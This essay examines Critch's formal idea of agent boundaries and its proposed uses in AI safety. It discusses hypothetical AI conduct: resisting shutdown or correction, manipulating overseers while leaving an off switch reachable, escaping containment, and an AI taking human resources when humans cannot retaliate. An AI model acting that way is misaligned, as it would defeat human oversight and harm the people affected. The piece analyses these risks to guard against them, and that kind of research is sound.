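Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, gave an objection he credited to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a causal graph has a node for each place at each moment, and a mouse will run left or right depending on what it smells. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, so one drawn around both of the mouse's possible positions will include places where the mouse isn't, and one drawn around a single position may miss the mouse. Finding out which way it ran doesn't help, because a blanket describes how the variables are related before anyone learns their values. The graph could instead have a node for "the mouse, wherever it is", but whoever drew it would need to have identified the mouse already.

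John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. Any random variable can be a blanket, as long as the inside and the outside are independent of each other once the variable's value is known. It could be the temperature of the mouse's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post saying that the argument had wrongly assumed the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

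Critch's definition allows for such variables because it treats the state of the boundary as a function of the state of the whole world, and the four parts needn't be separate regions of space. This flexibility also helps answer an objection. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms because living systems continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. However, a variable can represent the condition of a membrane even as the molecules in it change.

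Demski was still concerned that a blanket made of arbitrary variables may no longer have a clear causal direction, which Critch needs to distinguish inputs from outputs. One commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that every intervention in the physical model corresponds to one in the simpler model. This seems like the right kind of fix, but it would have to be added to Critch's definition.

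### Which histories count

In 2024 another LessWrong user, Dalcy, raised a problem that better variables would not solve. Infiltration is an average over possible histories of the world, so someone has to decide how likely each history is. Dalcy's example was Lenia, a computer simulation in which some patterns, called gliders, hold together as they move. If a glider drifts through an otherwise empty world, many arbitrary ways of dividing up that world will also have infiltration close to zero, because almost nothing happens that could cross a boundary. The glider's boundary stands out only if the histories include things that might break it, such as bullets.

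Suppose V′ always copies the coin through the same direct wire. Infiltration is 1 bit if the coin is fair, about 0.08 bits if it lands heads only 1% of the time, and zero if it always lands tails. An observer who had seen only tails would conclude that the boundary was perfect.

Dalcy proposes to fix this by examining the world's mechanisms and intervening on them. An experimenter who turned the coin over by hand would discover the wire at once. This seems right, and it matters for bargaining because people want to know whether a fence would hold if someone attacked it. A history in which nobody tried to get in provides little evidence about that.

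### Models and physical edges

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues criticise how Friston and his followers use Markov blankets. Statisticians originally used Markov blankets to describe which variables in a model are independent of which others. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use "Friston blankets" for supposed physical edges between organisms and their surroundings. They argue that inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires extra assumptions, and that many authors make this inference without noticing.

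One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both excite the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. In a causal graph, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. If we start from the spinal neurons instead, their effect is the leg's movement. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it, so that kick is part of the blanket too.

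Critch's definition avoids this difficulty because it separates the parts by time and direction of influence, so he can put the hammer in E and the struck tendon in P. But Bruineberg and colleagues also note that blankets depend on how detailed the model is. The hammer's effect passes through tendon, muscle and nerve, and a more detailed model will always contain a cause closer to the brain, so each of these could serve as the passive boundary. Critch defines his four parts over the true state of the world, which in principle makes infiltration a fact about the world. In practice nobody knows that state, and observers with different models may put the boundary in different places.

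### A program that looks for agents

In December 2025 Gunnar Zarncke, who writes on LessWrong, published a program that tries to find agents in raw data without being told which variables belong to which agent. It tests for something close to Critch's boundary, a Markov blanket that may leak up to a small fixed amount of information. The program first discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest into clusters that share a lot of information. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, and if the tests fail, it tries again with fewer clusters. It then sorts the variables in each cluster into inputs, outputs and internal states, and treats everything else as external. Zarncke tried the program on a simulation of simple machines in a shared environment.

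The program can find separate agents in simple cases, but it soon merges agents that interact or share resources. It also merges agents that do exactly the same thing, so several solar panels that respond identically to the sun, for example, are identified as one agent even if they are far apart. Variables that rarely change also cause problems, and Zarncke had to redesign the simulated machines to have fewer rare changes.

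Some of this comes from the way the program forms clusters, but Critch's definition has a similar gap. If two systems each have a perfect boundary, and chance affects them independently, the pair also has a perfect boundary. An observer therefore can't use the formulas to determine whether a party to a negotiation is one person, a household or two strangers. Merging interacting agents is especially awkward for bargaining theory, since bargainers interact by definition.

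The program does not yet find agents in real-world data. Zarncke expects several obstacles: observers can't see most of what happens inside people, an overlooked common cause could hide the boundary between two agents, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. Like Dalcy, he thinks interventions would help, since people often find out whether something is an agent by prodding it.

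### Whether the idea is rigorous enough to cite

In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov used "boundary" to describe an AI that leaves people alone whether or not it values them, and linked to Critch's posts. Another user, who had never heard of Critch, objected that *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* had no entry for the concept and dismissed it as one person's opinion. Someone who had read all the posts thought Critch was very smart but found his ideas confusing and far from rigorous. Another called them philosophical speculation and complained that Nesov had cited them as if they were well established.

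Nesov replied that he had linked to Critch only to explain what he meant by a word. One defender added that the everyday idea of respecting people's boundaries was enough for the point, even without a formal theory. Nesov's use seems fair, since a proposed definition can show what someone means without being an established result. Critch also makes a larger claim, which he labels as speculation, that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm among living systems. He suspects there is a theorem behind it, but *Part 3a* doesn't prove one.

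In June 2026 IanWS, another LessWrong user, made nearly the opposite complaint in an essay comparing agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, to continental philosophy. IanWS liked Critch's series and found the informal idea useful, but worried that expressing the metaphor mathematically, as *Part 3a* does with Markov blankets, gives an approximate idea more precision than it can justify. The essay treats *Part 3a* as a mild example and criticises other arguments about AI risk more harshly. One commenter saw a tension in faulting a field for both too little rigour and too much formalism.

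The worry is reasonable when applied to the numbers, since an infiltration of 0.5 bits means little until someone has justified the choice of parts and histories. But IanWS doesn't point to an error in the formulas. Writing them down helped Demski state an exact objection and then identify the assumption that made it fail, and helped Dalcy trace a vague unease about gliders to the choice of histories.

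## What could the concept contribute to AI safety?

In *Part 1*, Critch claims in passing that whether AI causes human extinction will depend on whether the boundaries of human bodies, minds, territory and cyberspace hold. Five months later, *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) applies the concept to eight problems in AI alignment: preference plasticity (people's preferences change, and an AI could change them), corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction), mesa-optimisers (trained systems that pursue goals of their own), containment, consequentialism without limits, mild optimisation (knowing when a job is done well enough), impact regularisation (penalising side effects) and counterfactuals in decision theory (what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently). Critch acknowledges that each probably deserves its own essay, and most get only a few paragraphs. Corrigibility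 and consequentialism best illustrate what the concept adds.

### Opening a boundary to correction

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off or altered, because either would make it less likely to achieve that goal. Critch describes an AI that resists as one whose boundary is too well defended for humans to get through. A corrigible AI opens that boundary so that people can shut it down, stop an action before it happens or rewrite its code. It must also respect the boundary around the human's own thinking about whether to correct it, a requirement Garrabrant suggested. Otherwise, an AI could leave its off switch accessible but persuade everyone not to use it.

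Critch treats preference plasticity as the same problem in reverse, since here the AI's influence crosses the human's boundary. People constantly pick up each other's preferences, and he thinks this is much of what holds societies together, so he doesn't want them to be closed to all influence. He looks instead for rules about when to open a boundary, and hopes that biology will suggest some, because the cells of an embryo build a body by opening and closing channels to their neighbours.

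The concept of boundaries helps show that resisting correction and manipulating the person who might make it are closely related faults. But it doesn't explain how to make an AI willing to open its boundary to correction, and Critch's measure of infiltration can count correction as a violation while missing manipulation. Engineers who rewrite an AI's code commit infiltration by this measure because they change its viscera directly, but a manipulative argument doesn't count because it reaches a person through the eyes and ears. An AI trained only to keep infiltration low, in itself and in people, would learn to block the engineers and could go on manipulating them.

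### The electrician

Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Many alignment researchers worry that a powerful AI reasoning this way would resist any correction or containment that interfered with its goal. Critch's alternative is "scoped consequentialism", in which an agent has a goal and a scope. The scope covers the features of the world that the agent may consider and use in pursuing the goal, so it limits how the agent thinks as well as what it does.

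Critch's example is an electrician who comes to repair the wiring in your home. The electrician may affect your household only through repairs you have agreed to. Sneaking in to unplug the living-room heater is out of bounds, even if it would prevent an electrical fault. So is rigging a broken thermostat to email your mother from your account, even though the electrician has directly touched only electrical equipment. You are the boundary between your home and the electrician. When you open that boundary for a repair, the repair becomes the boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life.

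Critch thinks it would be a mistake to combine the goal and the scope into a single objective. Suppose an electrician scores 1 point for each future fault prevented and loses 20 for entering uninvited. This electrician would enter uninvited to prevent 25 faults, but not to prevent 5. An electrician with a separate scope wouldn't consider entering uninvited.

A strict scope can also do harm, since it might stop an electrician who smells gas from mentioning it. Critch allows some leeway. If the electrician overhears you discussing a television series on the phone and joins in with a joke, nobody should complain to the company. But somebody has to decide how much leeway to allow, and that decision matters far more for an AI that can do a great deal of harm while technically on the job. An observer also couldn't discover the scope just by measuring flows of information. The email is a violation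 because of what you agreed to when you asked for the repair.

### Boundaries and preferences

Throughout *Part 3b*, Critch avoids saying that humans *prefer* an AI to respect a boundary, because he thinks boundaries are more fundamental than preferences. Observers have to infer preferences from behaviour, but different observers can often detect the same boundary by measuring how much information crosses it. To contain an AI, Critch would have engineers define its box by the information that may pass through it. Some people had instead suggested that a well-aligned AI would stay in its box simply because humans preferred it to.

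One commenter objected that preferences are part of the world like anything else, and that some may be entirely visible, for example in a program's source code. The commenter granted that human preferences usually aren't. The reply was that hidden preferences are probably hidden inside a boundary, which would make the boundary easier to find and check than the preferences. This seems right for people, and for much of today's AI too, since developers can read every number in a neural network and still not know what it will pursue.

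Critch gave another argument in the comments under his *Acausal normalcy* (2023). Someone had asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their utility functions. Critch replied that they would first have to decide whether to merge, how, and how much, and that one of them might have exaggerated its preferences to exploit the merger. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each starts with a utility equal to its share. One then modifies itself so that its utility is 1,000 times its share. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, the modified agent gets everything. If they maximise the product, and each would get nothing without an agreement, they still get 50 units each. Garrabrant had compared adding utilities to having no boundary and multiplying them to having one.

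The example supports Critch's view that agents need to settle who the parties are, and what each will have if bargaining fails, before they can combine preferences. It doesn't show that physical or informational boundaries are the way to settle this, and his formulas can't be used to tell one agent from two.

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch says that respecting a boundary means approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. An AI that follows this rule must still learn something about people's preferences, because it has to know what they will consent to. But that is much less than learning everything they want, and the AI can ask before it crosses a boundary. This advantage is more modest than avoiding preferences entirely, but it is probably the most useful one for AI safety.

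### Dalrymple's minimal conditions

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, wanted to use boundaries in a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture. People and AI systems would build a mathematical model of the world, and a powerful AI could then carry out only plans that provably meet certain conditions within the model. Dalrymple hopes that a fairly small set of conditions would make human survival very likely, without anyone having to specify all of human ethics. He calls this idea the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

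*Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* quotes his statement of the idea. He finds it plausible that some natural property lies strictly between "don't kill everyone" and all the principles humanity would endorse on ideal reflection. His optimism came largely from Critch and Garrabrant's work on boundaries.

An example in *Safety First* shows how little Dalrymple is asking for. He expects that an AI working under such conditions couldn't cure cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's Markov blanket and treating it would mean crossing that blanket. But the AI could protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside. Pandemics are a harder case than he suggests, because a virus that someone breathes in, like poisoned food, might not register as infiltration.

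Dalrymple pointed out in 2024 that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting a patient's skin, even if the patient had asked for the operation. He wanted a theory of "boundary protocols", meaning rules for opening a boundary by consent. He thought that Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if it worked, but he couldn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

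In the same exchange, his questioner suggested that boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that people would also need to specify things no boundary obviously contains, such as clean air and clean water, along with a short list of other requirements. Dalrymple didn't dispute this. An AI could, for example, kill everyone by using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, without first breaking anyone's skin.

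A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted that any finite set of rules would ensure survival. *Safety First* itself warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Dalrymple's hypothesis requires only a high probability of survival, so a few gaps in the rules wouldn't refute it. But a capable AI searching for effective plans is more likely to find those gaps than chance would be.

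### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took the larger plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, where he set up the Safeguarded AI programme. In the original programme thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a checkable proof that it meets a safety specification. His sample specification is about harm and doesn't use boundaries. It requires that

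P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, but would not have been if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The formula leaves "harmed" to be defined in the model, and Critch's boundaries could help define it. The formula also includes a fallback, which is what would happen if the AI did nothing. This fallback is close to Gauthier's baseline.

Doing nothing is sometimes the wrong baseline for measuring harm. If an AI that runs a power grid stops working and blacks out a city, its behavior is the same as the baseline, so the formula can never count the blackout as harm by the AI. A commenter on *Part 3b* discussed a similar problem, in which a farmer and a doctor each fail to save someone having a heart attack. We blame only the doctor, because we expect doctors to help. The commenter proposed a default of leaving others alone and doing whatever one has agreed to do for them. This handles the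 power grid well, but it relies largely on the agreement to explain why the blackout counts as harm.

The programme has since moved further from these ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that there was little point in paying a separate team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the gatekeeper needed. He has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The new director, Nora Ammann, published a second version of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, is starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

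Ammann's thesis does not use boundaries in Critch's sense, but the programme may still protect one. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and *Part 1* gives a firewall as an example of a boundary.

Ammann also wants researchers to work on bargaining solutions for combining different people's views about which risks are acceptable. The researchers will need to specify what happens if those people don't agree.

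### Steve and Bob

A commenter on *Part 1* argued that no fallback for an AI's goals would suit everyone. In the commenter's example, Steve believes that heretics must be tortured, and Bob, whom Steve considers a heretic, refuses to be tortured. If they can't agree on what the AI should do and it leaves everyone alone as a fallback, Bob is content, but Steve thinks something terrible has happened.

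In Nash's theory, the disagreement point is whatever would happen if the parties failed to agree, whether or not anyone likes it. But the designers of a powerful AI can choose what it will do when others disagree, so Steve and Bob have a reason to fight over this fallback as well as the agreement itself.

Critch's veil-of-ignorance test can fail to protect Bob when many people want him tortured. Suppose that leaving Bob alone gives him 0 and Steve −10, while torturing him gives him −100 and Steve 0. Someone with an equal chance of being either man expects −5 if Bob is left alone and −50 if he is tortured, and so would leave him alone. With nineteen Steves and one Bob, the averages are −9.5 and −5, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the twenty would choose torture. Rawls's rule of favoring whoever is worst off would still protect Bob, but not if leaving heresy unpunished gave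 each Steve −200.

These calculations require comparing Steve's outrage with Bob's pain on a common scale, which utility theory doesn't supply. They also assume that the veil hides people's convictions. If Steve knows what he believes but not whether he is a heretic, he may accept the risk of torture as just, in which case the two would never have agreed to respect each other's membranes. If the veil hides his beliefs too, Steve can fairly say that he isn't the person who made the agreement.

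A simpler answer is that Bob alone should decide what happens to his body, whatever Steve feels about it. A rule that protects bodies gives this answer directly, and most people would accept it. But the answer is a moral judgement against Steve, so Critch can't present it as a neutral position that both men would have agreed to. The veil-of-ignorance test therefore can't justify protecting Bob unless we first decide which of Steve's preferences should count.

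### When nobody can retaliate

A person's skin and a locked door might protect them from another person, but not from a powerful AI. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argued that people's boundaries hold in practice because anyone who violates them can expect retaliation. The commenter thought this threat would hardly deter an AI that could replace humans at every job.

Suppose B in the bargaining example is an AI that could take all 40 of A's outside offer at no cost if the talks failed. The disagreement point would then be (0, 40), and A's share would fall from 70 to 30. A would still get something because the AI would need A's cooperation to produce the rest. If the AI could produce the full 100 alone, the disagreement point would be (0, 100) and A would get nothing.

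Critch's hypothesis in *Acausal normalcy* offers another reason for restraint. He suggests that civilisations that never communicate could still work out which norms most of the others would endorse, and that these norms probably include respect for boundaries. His reasons are that boundaries are easy to notice and that moral beings need them to exist.

Critch (2026) gives this argument in more detail in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. He imagines asking members of every kind of intelligent civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, with all of them trying to give the most common answer. He defines stealing as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets stable expectations about who controls what. Any civilisation needs some such expectations to plan, while it is hard to describe one that thrives on the norm that stealing is good.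 Because this asymmetry is easy to see, Critch expects "bad" to be the focal answer. He also expects them to favour stable resource boundaries, and to prefer bargaining and consent to seizure.

One commenter on the essay doubted that stealing would be a salient idea for minds very different from ours. Another thought that many civilisations would find the question of whether stealing is good or bad unnatural and split it in two, agreeing that it is bad to steal from one's own group and good to steal from outsiders. Critch had anticipated something like this and argued that such civilisations could still recognise the broader norm. But an AI might well regard humans as outsiders. Critch's definition of stealing also excludes stable predation and parasitism, so it might not count as stealing if an AI took a predictable share of human output every year. His norm about resource boundaries covers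 this case better because it also rules out coercion.

Critch himself says that recognising a norm is different from obeying it. He argues that an AI would benefit from being a trustworthy partner to others it might meet. In the bargaining example, the AI would get 30 instead of 70 if it respected A's property, a loss of 40. If it saw a 10% chance that powerful outsiders would find out about a violation, they would need to be able to make it lose more than 400 to deter it. A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* adds that agents who feel less threatened have less reason to be nice, and that humans may not be advanced enough to count as partners. The reviewer also wonders whether our treatment of animals has already marked us as a species that others may exploit.

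Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey norms about boundaries. He also agreed with a commenter that these norms are unlikely to matter much while humanity is building its first very powerful AI.

Dalrymple proposed restoring the threat of retaliation. He thought that a world with powerful and alien AI systems would need a "night watchman" that could credibly threaten force, perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Humans couldn't retaliate against the watchman either, so they would need proof in advance that it respected their boundaries. That proof would have to account for consent, or the watchman would stop surgeons from operating on willing patients, but Dalrymple couldn't see how to express consent mathematically.
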